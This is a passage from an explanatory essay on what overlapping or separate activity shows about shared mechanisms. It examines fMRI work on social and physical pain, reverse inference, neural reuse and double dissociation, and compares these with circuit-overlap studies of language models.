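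The evidence for a network common to all nine tasks is weaker than it looks. Hugdahl and colleagues counted a voxel as jointly active if it passed a lenient threshold in every study. They set the threshold so that a voxel with no real effect in any study would pass all nine with a probability of 0.0001, which makes the threshold for a single study the ninth root of 0.0001, or p < 0.36. A voxel that responds to only eight of the tasks would therefore pass the ninth 36% of the time. Passing all nine is good evidence that a voxel responds to some of the tasks, but not that it responds to all of them. Hugdahl and colleagues also ran a stricter check, counting the studies in which each voxel was active at p < 0.001, and the same regions stood out.

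Most of the nine studies compared the task with rest, so their maps would include everything that any task requires. This helps explain the similarity, and it means we can learn little from the overlap about deduction or mental rotation in particular.

### Belief reasoning and attention

A more closely matched control condition does not remove the effects of blurring and averaging. People use a region near the right temporo-parietal junction, above and behind the ear, when they think about what someone else believes. A region in nearly the same place becomes active when something appears where they did not expect it. An earlier study by Mitchell found that the two activations overlapped substantially, which suggested that thinking about other people's beliefs and redirecting attention share a process.

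Scholz and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller voxels, about 6 cubic millimetres instead of the 84 in Mitchell's study. Their 21 participants read stories about someone's false belief or about an outdated photograph or map. In the other task, an arrow usually, but not always, pointed to the side of the screen where a target would appear.

As in the earlier study, the region that each task activated also responded, on average, to the other task. But in the 11 people who had a clear activation for both tasks, only 3% of the active voxels were active in both (range 0 to 10%). The peak for attention was 6 to 10 millimetres above the peak for beliefs, which is only one or two voxels at Mitchell's resolution. Scholz and colleagues suggest that each region's average response to the other task came from a few voxels at its edge.

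The 3% overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two activations differed in size. The attention cluster averaged 52 voxels and the belief cluster 268, so even if the smaller had been entirely inside the larger, the index would have been only about 19%. Single-person maps are also noisy, so even two maps of the same task would not match perfectly. Scholz and colleagues partly dealt with the size difference by adjusting the thresholds for the group maps until the two activations had 82 and 72 voxels. The index could then have been as high as 88%, but it was 5%. The distance between the peaks is further evidence, because it does not depend on the threshold.

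### Pattern correlation

Scholz and colleagues also used a method that looks for differences within an overlap. Peelen and Downing (2007) explain it in *Using multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI data to interpret overlapping functional activations*. Two tasks can raise a region's average activity equally but do so through different voxels. Take four voxels with these responses:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
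|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Task B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Task C | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

All three tasks activate all four voxels. But across voxels, the correlation between A and C is 1, because the voxels that respond most to A also respond most to C. The correlation between A and B is −1. In the right temporo-parietal junction, the responses to beliefs and to unexpected targets were almost unrelated. One response accounted for 1% or 3% of the variation in the other, depending on which task defined the region.

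A high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because two tasks can have similar patterns without using the same neurons. A voxel near a large blood vessel may respond strongly to any task. The 30,000 neurons for task A and the 30,000 for task B in the earlier example would also produce similar patterns if some voxels contained more of both groups than others did.

A correlation near zero can mean that the tasks use different neurons, or only that the maps are noisy. To tell which, researchers can measure each task twice and correlate the two patterns for the same task. These correlations set a ceiling for the correlation between tasks, just as repeated extractions do for circuits.

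### Social exclusion and physical pain

The best-known dispute of this kind is about whether rejection hurts in the same sense as a burn. In *Does Rejection Hurt?*, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003) scanned people (13, according to Scientific American) while they played Cyberball, a computer game in which three players throw a ball to each other. The participants believed that the other two players were real people, but a program controlled both. They first watched the others play, supposedly because of a technical fault. They then joined in, and in a final round they received seven throws before the others excluded them.

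The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of each hemisphere's inner surface, was more active when people were excluded than when they were included. The more active it was, the more distress they reported, with a correlation of up to 0.88. Earlier studies had linked the same region to the unpleasantness of physical pain rather than its location or intensity. Eisenberger and colleagues concluded that social and physical pain have a "common neuroanatomical basis".

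But the study compared its results with published results on physical pain from other people in other laboratories. None of its own participants felt physical pain. The correlation is also probably too high, because it comes from a small group and from the voxels where a search of the brain found the strongest relationship.

Eisenberger and colleagues considered whether the cingulate activity might reflect attention instead of distress. They argued against this because activity rose with reported distress, and because the region was more active when people watched the game than when they played it, although playing should require more attention. The second argument is weakened by the order of the rounds, since watching always came first, when the situation was new. The result is also a problem for the theory, because people in the watching round thought a technical fault was keeping them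 out, so nobody had rejected them. If the region responded anyway, it may detect anything that goes wrong, and would then be active in social pain, physical pain and many other situations.

Later work did not always find the same region. *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity*, a study of borderline personality disorder, cites a meta-analysis of rejection studies that confirmed activity in the anterior insula, a deep fold of cortex in the side of the brain. It did not confirm activity in the dorsal (upper) part of the anterior cingulate, but found activity lower down.

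Kross and colleagues (2011), in *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain*, tested both kinds of pain in the same people, all of whom had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. In one task they looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about being rejected, and in the other they received painful heat. Both tasks activated the secondary somatosensory cortex and the dorsal posterior insula, which process the bodily sensation of pain and not only its unpleasantness.

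This overlap is stronger evidence than the one from 2003 because both activations were measured in the same people, and because it includes regions that few other tasks activate. Kross and colleagues checked the second point against a database of more than 500 published studies. In some places, up to 88% of the activations came from studies of physical pain, so the overlap seemed to satisfy the second premise.

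### Cross-decoding and the separation of the two

Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, reached the opposite conclusion. Kross was a coauthor, and the data for 40 of the 60 participants came from the 2011 study. The ordinary activation maps still overlapped, but Woo and colleagues based their conclusion on patterns of activity across voxels.

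A classifier is a program that gives each voxel a weight and adds up the weighted readings to decide which condition a person was in. Researchers use cross-decoding to test whether a classifier trained on one task also works on another. If it does, the tasks have some pattern in common. Woo and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise painful heat and another to recognise rejection, then tested both on people whose scans they had left out of the training.

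| | Painful heat or mild warmth? | Former partner or friend? |
|---|---|---|
| Pain classifier | 92% | 59% |
| Rejection classifier | 59% | 80% |

Neither score of 59% was significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Woo and colleagues argue that no single process can explain these results. If both classifiers measured only how strongly an experience grabs attention, the pain classifier's results would imply that heat grabs more attention than a former partner's photograph, and the rejection classifier's results would imply the opposite. Participants had also rated the two experiences as about equally unpleasant.

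The argument rules out a single process, but not a shared process alongside separate ones. The training makes a shared process hard to see, because the pain classifier had to distinguish heat from all the other conditions, including rejection. An invented case with three voxels shows the problem. Voxel 1 responds to both kinds of pain, voxel 2 only to heat and voxel 3 only to rejection:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
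|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejection | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Warmth or friend | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The linear classifier that separates heat from everything else by the widest margin has weights in the ratio 2 : 5 : −4. Heat then scores 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 9. Rejection scores 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0, the same as looking at a friend, so the classifier distinguishes the two only at chance, even though voxel 1 responds strongly to both heat and rejection. A classifier trained only to tell heat from warmth has weights in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0. Heat scores 5 and rejection scores 4, so this classifier would classify both as heat.

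Woo and colleagues were looking for patterns specific to each experience, and they acknowledge that the second kind of training is better for finding shared patterns. They used it in a further test, training classifiers on a small sphere of tissue around each voxel. The dorsal anterior cingulate, the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex all contained information about both experiences, but classifiers trained there on one experience did not detect the other. In part of the cingulate, the two classifiers were 71% and 85% accurate on their own tasks and about 50% accurate on the other task. These figures are not independent evidence, because the researchers chose that part of the cingulate after seeing that it separated the two experiences in the same people.

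The patterns in these regions were also uncorrelated within individuals. Cross-decoding did work in a few other regions, including the right temporo-parietal junction and the striatum. Woo and colleagues associate these regions with memory, motivation and thinking about other people rather than with pain itself.

Blood flow blurs the signal, so two similar voxel patterns may come from different neurons, whereas two reliably different patterns must reflect some difference in neural activity. Comparing voxel patterns is therefore better at showing that tasks differ in their neural activity than that they share it. Even so, tasks may have neurons in common when cross-decoding fails, because the common pattern may be too weak or too finely mixed to detect.

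The conclusion changed because the method changed. Woo and colleagues got the same result when they left out the 20 new participants. Discover's *Social Pain, Physical Pain* praised them for changing their minds and credited a 2012 blog post with the earlier objection that the anterior insula and anterior cingulate become active in many other situations.

The same question arises about feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) reported separate patterns for the two. But *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain in others?* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2024) applied a published pattern for physical pain to other scans and could tell images of pain from images without pain. The paper describes the question as unresolved. Pattern analysis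 can also show that two tasks are alike. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) found similar patterns whether people saw an injury to a limb or a face expressing pain.

### What defenders of the overlap reply

Supporters of the pain theory can answer that they never claimed social and physical pain were completely identical. Eisenberger (2015), in *Social Pain and the Brain*, argues that social pain relies on some of the same regions as physical pain. The review appeared online two months before the paper by Woo and colleagues, so Eisenberger could not respond to their results in it. The activation maps do support her claim, but social and physical pain could still involve completely separate neurons within the shared regions.

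Supporters also cite chemical evidence. The brain's own opioids play a part in both physical pain and rejection, and the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) seems to reduce hurt feelings too. Woo and colleagues reply that the brain may release the same substances in response to any stressful event. A drug that dampens unpleasant feelings in general would ease both physical pain and hurt feelings even if the brain represented them separately.

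*Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* offers some support for a weak resemblance between pain and rejection. It compared scans of people in pain with published patterns for several unpleasant experiences. The average correlation was 0.074 with the pattern for physical pain, 0.017 with the one for rejection and 0.006 with the one for negative emotion caused by pictures. The correlation with rejection was statistically reliable and higher than the one with negative emotion. This suggests that pain and rejection may have a little more in common than being unpleasant, although a correlation of 0.017 accounts for almost none of the variation in the scans.

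### Individual neurons in mice

Tye, Jia and colleagues (2025) examined the question in single neurons in *Social Exclusion Amplifies Behavioral Responses to Physical Pain via Insular Neuromodulation*, a preprint from Tye's laboratory at the Salk Institute. They placed a mouse behind a glass wall through which it could see three cagemates drinking chocolate milkshake. In one control condition only one cagemate was drinking, and in the other the milkshake was delivered with no cagemates present.

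The mice were later placed on a hot plate. Relative to their own earlier behaviour, excluded mice licked their paws more than mice that had seen only the milkshake, and mice that had watched a single cagemate were in between. Exclusion thus seemed to make physical pain worse.

Tye and colleagues then recorded individual neurons in the anterior insula and followed the same ones through exclusion and pinpricks. If exclusion worked by activating the neurons for physical pain, more neurons should have responded to both pinpricks and exclusion than to both pinpricks and the control conditions. The proportions did not differ significantly. They report no significant evidence that the two kinds of pain converge on the same neurons in this region, though they do not rule it out. The test also leaves open whether some neurons respond to pain and to all three conditions alike, for instance because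 the mouse cannot reach the milkshake in any of them.

The activity of the whole population did change. Before the mouse's time in the box, a classifier could presumably use this activity to tell pinpricks from harmless touches. It could do so after the condition without other mice, but not after exclusion or after watching one cagemate. Tye and colleagues suspected neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how large groups of neurons respond. Oxytocin levels in the insula changed with the mouse's behaviour only during exclusion. They were higher when the mouse turned away from its cagemates than when it tried to reach them. When the researchers blocked oxytocin receptors in the insula, excluded mice licked their paws even more on the hot plate, so oxytocin seems to protect against the effect.

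It is less clear that this protection is specific to exclusion. Earlier research had found that oxytocin in the insula reduces pain, so blocking it might intensify pain in any mouse. To find out, the researchers would need to give the same drug to mice that had not been excluded.

Tye and colleagues say that their findings support the theory of a pain overlap. The findings support a version in which social pain changes how the brain processes physical pain, which does not require the same neurons to represent both. Similarly, ablating one task's circuit in a language model can harm another task indirectly, even if the two circuits share no components.

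### Similar activation, different networks

Activation maps leave out the connections between regions. In *Similarity in evoked responses does not imply similarity in macroscopic network states*, Rasero, Betzel and colleagues (2024) measured both activation and connections in 242 people doing two tasks with conflicting information. In the Stroop task, people named a colour while distracting words appeared in other colours. In the Multi-Source Interference Task, they found the odd one out among three digits whose positions did not match the response buttons. The researchers compared trials with conflict to trials without it.

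They divided the brain into 268 regions, which gives 268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778 pairs. For each pair they standardised the activity of both regions and multiplied the two values at every moment:

e(t) = zᵢ(t) × zⱼ(t)

The product is 2.25 if both regions are 1.5 standard deviations above their averages, and −2.25 if one is above and the other below by the same amount. The average of these products over a whole scan is essentially the ordinary correlation between the regions. By keeping the product at each moment separate, Rasero and colleagues could test whether a pair of regions became more or less synchronised during conflict.

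They then measured how similar the two tasks were in activation and in these connections. They report Dice coefficients, which are twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. The table lists them converted to the Jaccard index.

| Similarity between the two tasks | Activation | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, group maps | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Jaccard index, group maps | 0.74 | 0.27 |
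| Rank correlation, clearest signals only | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Average rank correlation within one person | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| The same, clearest signals only | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Connections are harder to measure than activation, and noise makes any two maps look less alike. Rasero and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the regions and pairs of regions that had clear signals in both tasks. The gap between the group correlations shrank from 0.22 to about 0.14, so noise probably explains some of the difference but not all of it. Scanning people twice on the same task would show more directly how similar two maps can be for each measure.

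Rasero and colleagues cite an earlier computer model of a three-unit network that controls part of a lobster's digestive system, and their results fit it. In the model, quite different connection strengths produced the same activity in all three units. In circuit research, comparing nodes but not edges misses the same kind of difference. But the edges of a circuit stand for causal effects, whereas Rasero and colleagues measured which regions' activity rises and falls together. Two regions can show this pattern without any direct connection if a third region drives both.

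### Reverse inference

*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) criticises reverse inference, the reasoning behind many interpretations of activation maps. In an ordinary experiment, researchers use a task that requires a known mental process and find the regions it activates. In a reverse inference, they conclude from activity in a region that the person was using a particular process. For example, they may see activity in a region linked to pain and conclude that the participant felt something like pain.

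This conclusion follows with certainty only if no other process activates the region. Otherwise its strength depends, by Bayes' rule, on how selective the region is for that process. An inference from overlap relies on the same step, because it assumes that a region whose function was identified in one task has the same function in the other.

The 88% figure in the 2011 pain study was meant to address this criticism. It is the share of activations at a location that came from pain studies, but that share also depends on how many pain studies the database contains. Suppose a region is active in 60% of pain studies and 5% of others. If 100 of 500 studies concern pain, then 60 pain studies and 20 others activate the region, and 75% of its activations come from pain studies. If only 25 of the 500 concern pain, the share falls to 39%, even though the region's selectivity hasn't changed.

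The database also provides little evidence about an experience that few researchers had studied at the same intensity. When strong rejection activates a region that previously seemed specific to pain, rejection may involve pain, or the region may be less specific than researchers thought. The share of past activations favours neither explanation. Woo and colleagues compared patterns in the same regions, and their results favoured the second.

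Some philosophers and psychologists have defended reverse inference. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse Inference Is Not a Fallacy Per Se*, argues that researchers should calculate selectivity within the task at hand. A region may respond to dozens of processes, but if an experiment involves only two of them, the region's activity can be quite informative. Machery (2014), in *In Defense of Reverse Inference*, argues that researchers can ask which of two rival hypotheses makes an activation more likely, without calculating how probable either one is overall.

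Both replies narrow Poldrack's objection, but researchers still need to know how the region behaves in other conditions. The replies help most where the rival explanations would predict different activity. In Cyberball, exclusion is painful, unexpected and attention-grabbing at the same time, so restricting the inference to that task does not rule out the main rival explanations. Poldrack accepts reverse inference as a way of finding hypotheses that later experiments can test.

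### Neural reuse

In *Neural Reuse*, Anderson (2010) argues that the brain often puts existing circuits to new uses while they keep their old ones, which gives a reason to expect overlap between unrelated tasks. In his surveys of imaging studies, a typical region was active in tasks from many different domains, such as language, vision and reasoning. The domains differed more in which regions worked together than in which regions they used. Rasero and colleagues later found a similar contrast between two much more closely related tasks.

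Anderson distinguishes a region's working (the operation it performs) from its uses (the tasks that operation contributes to). A region that compares two quantities might help with both judging prices and catching a ball, tasks that would otherwise have little in common. If reuse is widespread, overlap is weak evidence that two tasks share a whole mechanism, though it might still reveal a shared step. The pain theory is itself a proposal about reuse, since Eisenberger and colleagues suggested that the system for social attachment had "piggybacked" on the one for physical pain.

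Colin Klein objected in a published commentary that active regions may contribute nothing to a task. Activity can spread from one region to others connected to it, and some regions may coordinate the rest instead of processing information. Counting activations would then exaggerate how often the brain reuses its parts. Voxel size is another problem for the theory, because neighbouring circuits within a voxel, with one use each, would look like a single circuit with several uses.

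Jackson and Woolgar (2018), in *Adaptive coding in the human brain*, tested the reuse of individual voxels. Participants judged whether a spike on one kind of object was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, and whether part of another kind of object was wide or narrow. For each judgement, the researchers found the 10% of voxels in a region that carried the most information, then counted how many voxels were in both sets. If each set has 200 voxels and 40 are in both, the reuse index is 40/200, or 20%.

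Jackson and Woolgar compared this index with the overlap they got after shuffling the condition labels. Shuffling removes the task information but keeps any tendency of particular voxels to look important in every analysis, for example because of their blood supply. Reuse was above chance in frontal and parietal regions that respond to many demanding tasks, but not in the visual cortex. They point out that one voxel can still contain separate groups of neurons for the two judgements.

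Recordings from monkeys give more direct evidence of reuse. In one study that Jackson and Woolgar describe, monkeys learned to sort one set of pictures into categories, then another. Of the prefrontal neurons that had distinguished the first categories, 44% changed their firing to reflect the second task. These neurons took part in both tasks but responded to different things in each. This supports the premise that the tasks share parts, but leaves open whether those parts have the same role in both, as a shared mechanism would require.

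### From voxels to model components

Two tasks can overlap in a voxel or an MLP block while depending on different neurons within it. Scholz and colleagues found little overlap between beliefs and attention once they used smaller voxels, much as Li and Subramani found little overlap between unrelated tasks once they compared neurons instead of whole components. In both fields, a lack of overlap at the coarse level is more informative than overlap, because two tasks that use none of the same blocks also use none of the same MLP neurons.

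A circuit built from each part's average importance over a thousand prompts can combine parts that the model never uses together, just as a group map can combine activations from different people. Comparing circuits for individual prompts helps avoid this, as does comparing maps within individual people.

Other difficulties apply only to brains. Blood vessels blur the boundaries between adjacent regions in a scan, and researchers have to align one person's brain with another's. In a language model, researchers can measure each attention head separately. Every copy of the model is identical, and running the same prompt twice can produce exactly the same activity. Much of the disagreement between repeated brain maps comes from measurement noise, whereas disagreement between repeated circuits comes from the choice of prompts, the extraction method and parts that can replace one another.

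The largest difference is that researchers can record and alter every unit of a model. Woo and colleagues could compare the patterns for pain and rejection, but they could not copy the activity for one into a person experiencing the other and see what that person felt. Tye and colleagues could record neurons and block a receptor in a mouse, but only in a small part of the brain. In a language model, anyone with access to the weights can replace a single value and see the effect on every later layer.

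Even with complete access, researchers still have to choose which units to compare. Cross-decoding can show that the same direction in a model's activity distinguishes the conditions of two tasks, but the model may not use that direction in either. For example, the classifier described earlier perfectly identified a task from activity at a single token, yet replacing or deleting that activity changed nothing. Researchers working on a language model can test whether a decoded pattern affects the answer, which brain researchers usually cannot do.

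## What low overlap shows about separate systems

Researchers also infer separate mechanisms from low overlap. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found that language models use largely different neurons for grammar, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They concluded that the models are organised into modules, like the human brain. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have made the same inference about patients for much longer and have learned when it fails.

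### Double dissociation in patients

In 2005, Varley and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to people with agrammatic aphasia, who have lost much of their ability to build and understand sentences. According to a review by Kisako and colleagues, even patients with severe agrammatism could do calculations with a nested structure. Adults who have already learned language and arithmetic apparently don't need an intact language system to calculate.

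This is only a single dissociation, and it has a simpler explanation than separate systems. Suppose both abilities draw on one system with a capacity of 10 units, the grammar tests need 8, and the sums need 4. After a stroke that reduces the capacity to 6, the patient will fail the grammar tests but still manage the sums. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which other patients show the opposite pattern, and neurologists have described people who speak normally but can no longer calculate. A single scale of difficulty can't explain both kinds of patient, because grammar would have to be harder than arithmetic for one and easier for the other.

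A double dissociation rules out a single common resource, but it doesn't establish a separate mechanism for each task. David Plaut made this point in 1995 in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, using a network that read words aloud by way of their meaning. One set of connections led from spelling to meaning, and another, the clean-up pathway, pulled a rough meaning towards the nearest correct one. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired concrete words more. The network had no module for either kind of word, but concrete words benefited more from clean-up because they had richer meanings.

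An invented miniature version shows how this works. The network reads a word correctly if the two pathways together supply at least 0.9 units of evidence for its meaning:

| | Concrete word | Abstract word |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the direct pathway | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Evidence from the clean-up pathway | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Total, both pathways intact | 1.2 (correct) | 1.2 (correct) |
| Total, direct pathway at half strength | 1.0 (correct) | 0.8 (wrong) |
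| Total, clean-up pathway at half strength | 0.8 (wrong) | 1.0 (correct) |

Both kinds of word use both pathways and follow the same rule, so the Jaccard index over pathways is 1. They differ only in how much they rely on each pathway. Removing either pathway completely would reveal this, because it brings both kinds of word below 0.9. Unlike a neuropsychologist, who can't choose the size of a stroke, a researcher with a language model can increase an ablation step by step and see whether the dissociation lasts.

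Plaut also compared many lesions of equal size and found that their effects varied, which is a problem for conclusions drawn from a single patient. In a model, researchers can repeat the lesion as often as they like.

### The language network and the multiple-demand network

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network by scanning people as they read sentences and lists of non-words, then keeping the regions that respond more to the sentences. Hanna and colleagues summarise an account in which this network responds equally to syntax and word meaning, and to speech and writing, and is similar across languages. It does not respond in this way to mathematics, music, computer code or reasoning about what other people believe. Mathematics, logic and code instead engage the multiple-demand network, a group of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many demanding tasks.

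A map of the brain regions that respond more to sentences than to non-words leaves out the visual regions needed for reading, because those respond to both alike. Two networks found with this kind of comparison can therefore have no overlap even if both tasks depend on the same visual regions.

Murphy and Woolnough criticise the account's heavy reliance on fMRI selectivity, and Forkel and Hagoort question whether the form of language can be separated from its use at all. Nakai and Okanoya found priming between sentences and arithmetic expressions, meaning that a structure in one domain affected how people processed a matching structure in the other. That would be surprising if the two domains shared no processing.

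### Grammatical tasks in language models

Hanna and colleagues (2025) looked for a counterpart of the brain's language network in five language models. Five of their ten tasks were formal, testing whether the model gets the form of language right, such as by making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. The other five were functional, using language for something else, such as recalling a capital or keeping track of objects. If the models had such a network, the circuits for formal tasks would overlap with one another but hardly at all with those for functional tasks.

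| Pairs of tasks | Median edge overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The subnetworks for pairs of formal tasks overlapped only slightly more than those for a formal and a functional task. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by overlap, three formal tasks clustered with a functional task about producing a later year, and the functional tasks about tracking people and objects clustered with hypernymy, a formal task. If low overlap meant separate systems, these models would have nearly as many systems as tasks.

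Some of the low overlap values are due to differences in circuit size. On average, the circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges, and the circuit for Colored Objects contained 3.00%. Even if the smaller circuit were entirely inside the larger one, their overlap index would be only 0.24.

Circuits for formal tasks also overlap with circuits for tasks that contain no sentences. In Llama 3 8B, this overlap averaged 0.09 across two such tasks: sums such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating the last of four random tokens. So although formal and functional tasks both use sentences, that is not the main reason for the small overlap between their circuits.

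They also repeated the analysis without the network common to all circuits. Every circuit shrank to half its size or less, but the median index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The exclusion must have removed some edges that not every circuit contained, perhaps every edge attached to an MLP block. If it had removed only k edges common to all circuits, no circuit could have had more than 2k edges to begin with. Any two circuits would then have had at most 3k different edges between them and an original index of at least 1/3, which is incompatible with a median of 0.11. But the same pairs still overlapped most after the exclusion, so shared MLP machinery evidently doesn't explain why some pairs overlap more than others.

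Cross-task faithfulness divided the tasks more clearly. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits worked on them, all five formal tasks formed one cluster. The cluster was more distinct for circuits made of whole components, or of single entries in the components' output vectors. Still, median faithfulness between formal tasks was only 0.11, so a circuit for one formal task typically recovers about a tenth of the model's behaviour on another. Even such low recovery doesn't prove that the mechanisms are mostly different, since one missing edge can disable a chain that two tasks otherwise share.

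"Grammar" may be too broad a category. The five formal tasks included naming the category that roses belong to, which has little to do with making a verb agree with its subject. Kryvosheieva and colleagues reported in 2025 that different types of syntactic agreement use the same units in large language models. A model could have a shared system for agreement without having one for everything the brain's language network supports.

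### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues tested more tasks, in six larger models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of prompts in which a small change reverses the right answer. In one task, the model has to identify how Ali feels, and the prompt changes from "Ali just won the competition" to "Ali just lost the competition". The researchers scored every MLP neuron with plain attribution patching and kept the top 0.1% for each task, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

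The sets of neurons found for two tasks had an average Jaccard index of 12.9% when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0% when they came from different domains. To test whether the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues gave the neurons found for one task misleading values while the model did another. If the model had to solve 86 + 15, for instance, these neurons received the activity they would have had for 86 + 16. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

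| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language and formal reasoning show a double dissociation. Disrupting language neurons harmed other language tasks and almost nothing else, while disrupting formal-reasoning neurons mainly harmed formal reasoning. The difference in damage was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

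Formal reasoning dominates the overall averages because its 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 pairs within a domain. If each domain counts equally, the average loss within domains is about 19 points instead of 25.9. Eight of the formal tasks are also closely related arithmetic tasks, which involve either adding and subtracting or multiplying and dividing, with two or three numbers, in digits or in words. High overlap between such tasks is more like the agreement between repeated extractions than evidence that different abilities share a system.

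Even within a domain, two tasks share only about 23% of their neurons, which is what an index of 12.9% means for sets of equal size. Tasks from different domains share about 6%, while random sets of this size would share 0.1%. So tasks from the same domain clearly overlap more, but the four domains don't use completely separate neurons.

### How far the separation extends

The difference between domains also shrinks as researchers include more neurons. The overlap figures below are averages over all six models, and the accuracy losses come from Qwen2.5 32B. The chance values are calculated from the set sizes, assuming neurons are drawn at random from the whole model.

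| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap by chance | Points lost within domains | Points lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

When the sets contain the top 5% of neurons, overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across domains. Han and colleagues note that larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance explains only about a quarter of the 10.2% overlap. Their other explanation fits the figures better: larger sets include less specialised neurons that many tasks use.

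This is the gradual loss of specificity we would expect from Plaut's network. A small lesion barely affects other domains, while a larger one lowers their performance by 16.6 points. The domains differ in the neurons they rely on most, but they also depend on many of the same less important ones.

The result also depends on the kind of ablation. Replacing neurons' activity with misleading values pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, so a large loss shows that the neurons can carry the answer, not that the model needs them. When Han and colleagues substituted average activity in Qwen2.5 32B, performance on physical reasoning fell by only 1.8 points after they disrupted that domain's neurons and 0.9 points after they disrupted those of other domains. Disrupting the domain's own neurons still did more damage, but the model hardly needed the top 0.1% of neurons for physical reasoning.

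They also asked the model a free-form question about two rubber bands, one of which had been left in a hot car. Setting the language neurons to zero produced an answer with sound physics but grammatical errors, while setting the physical-reasoning neurons to zero produced an answer with good grammar but wrong physics. This illustrates the dissociation, but it is a single example, and they ablated the top 5% of neurons, the level at which specificity is weakest.

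### Arithmetic and language with the same materials

The four domains differ in vocabulary as well as in what the model has to do. Kisako and colleagues separated these differences by using the same arithmetic expressions for different tasks. The models had to calculate an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3", calculate it when it was written in words, or spell it out without calculating it. Two other tasks involved only structure. The models had to find the term to calculate first in "6 + 2 * 5" and the head word of the lowest constituent in a short sentence, such as "students" in "many students study".

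The table shows how much of Qwen3 8B's behaviour on each task a given circuit recovered. Each circuit contains the top 2.5% of edges.

| Circuit for | Calculating, digits | Calculating, words | Spelling out | Parsing an expression | Parsing a sentence | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating, digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Calculating, words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
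| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parsing an expression | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The two calculation circuits were nearly interchangeable, although one came from digits and the other from words. Both failed completely on agreement. Vocabulary therefore can't be what separates calculation from agreement. This is better evidence for a division by ability than a comparison of tasks that differ in both vocabulary and ability would be.

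Transfer was better from the language tasks to calculation, however. The agreement circuit recovered 0.24 of performance on calculation, which is 40% of the calculation circuit's own score. The circuits for gendered pronouns and category names recovered 0.23 and 0.29. On average, these three language circuits did about as well on calculation (0.25) as on one another's tasks (0.27).

These figures are only weak evidence that calculation and language share much, because the language circuits score barely above the minimum. All ten circuits recovered at least 0.20 of calculation, including those for tasks with no obvious connection to it, most likely because of general-purpose edges. In Gemma 2 2B, where the minimum is close to zero, the circuits for the same language tasks recovered only 0.02 to 0.09. Like an overlap, a cross-task score needs to be compared with results from unrelated circuits.

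Neither of the two parsing circuits did well on the other's task, even though sentences and arithmetic expressions both have parts nested inside parts. But the circuit for parsing an expression also recovered only 0.24 of calculation, no more than the agreement circuit did. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models calculate using memorised results or a collection of rules of thumb, rather than by parsing expressions step by step. If so, the absence of a shared parser reflects the models' unusual way of calculating, and a model that calculated as people do might still use one parser for both sentences and expressions.

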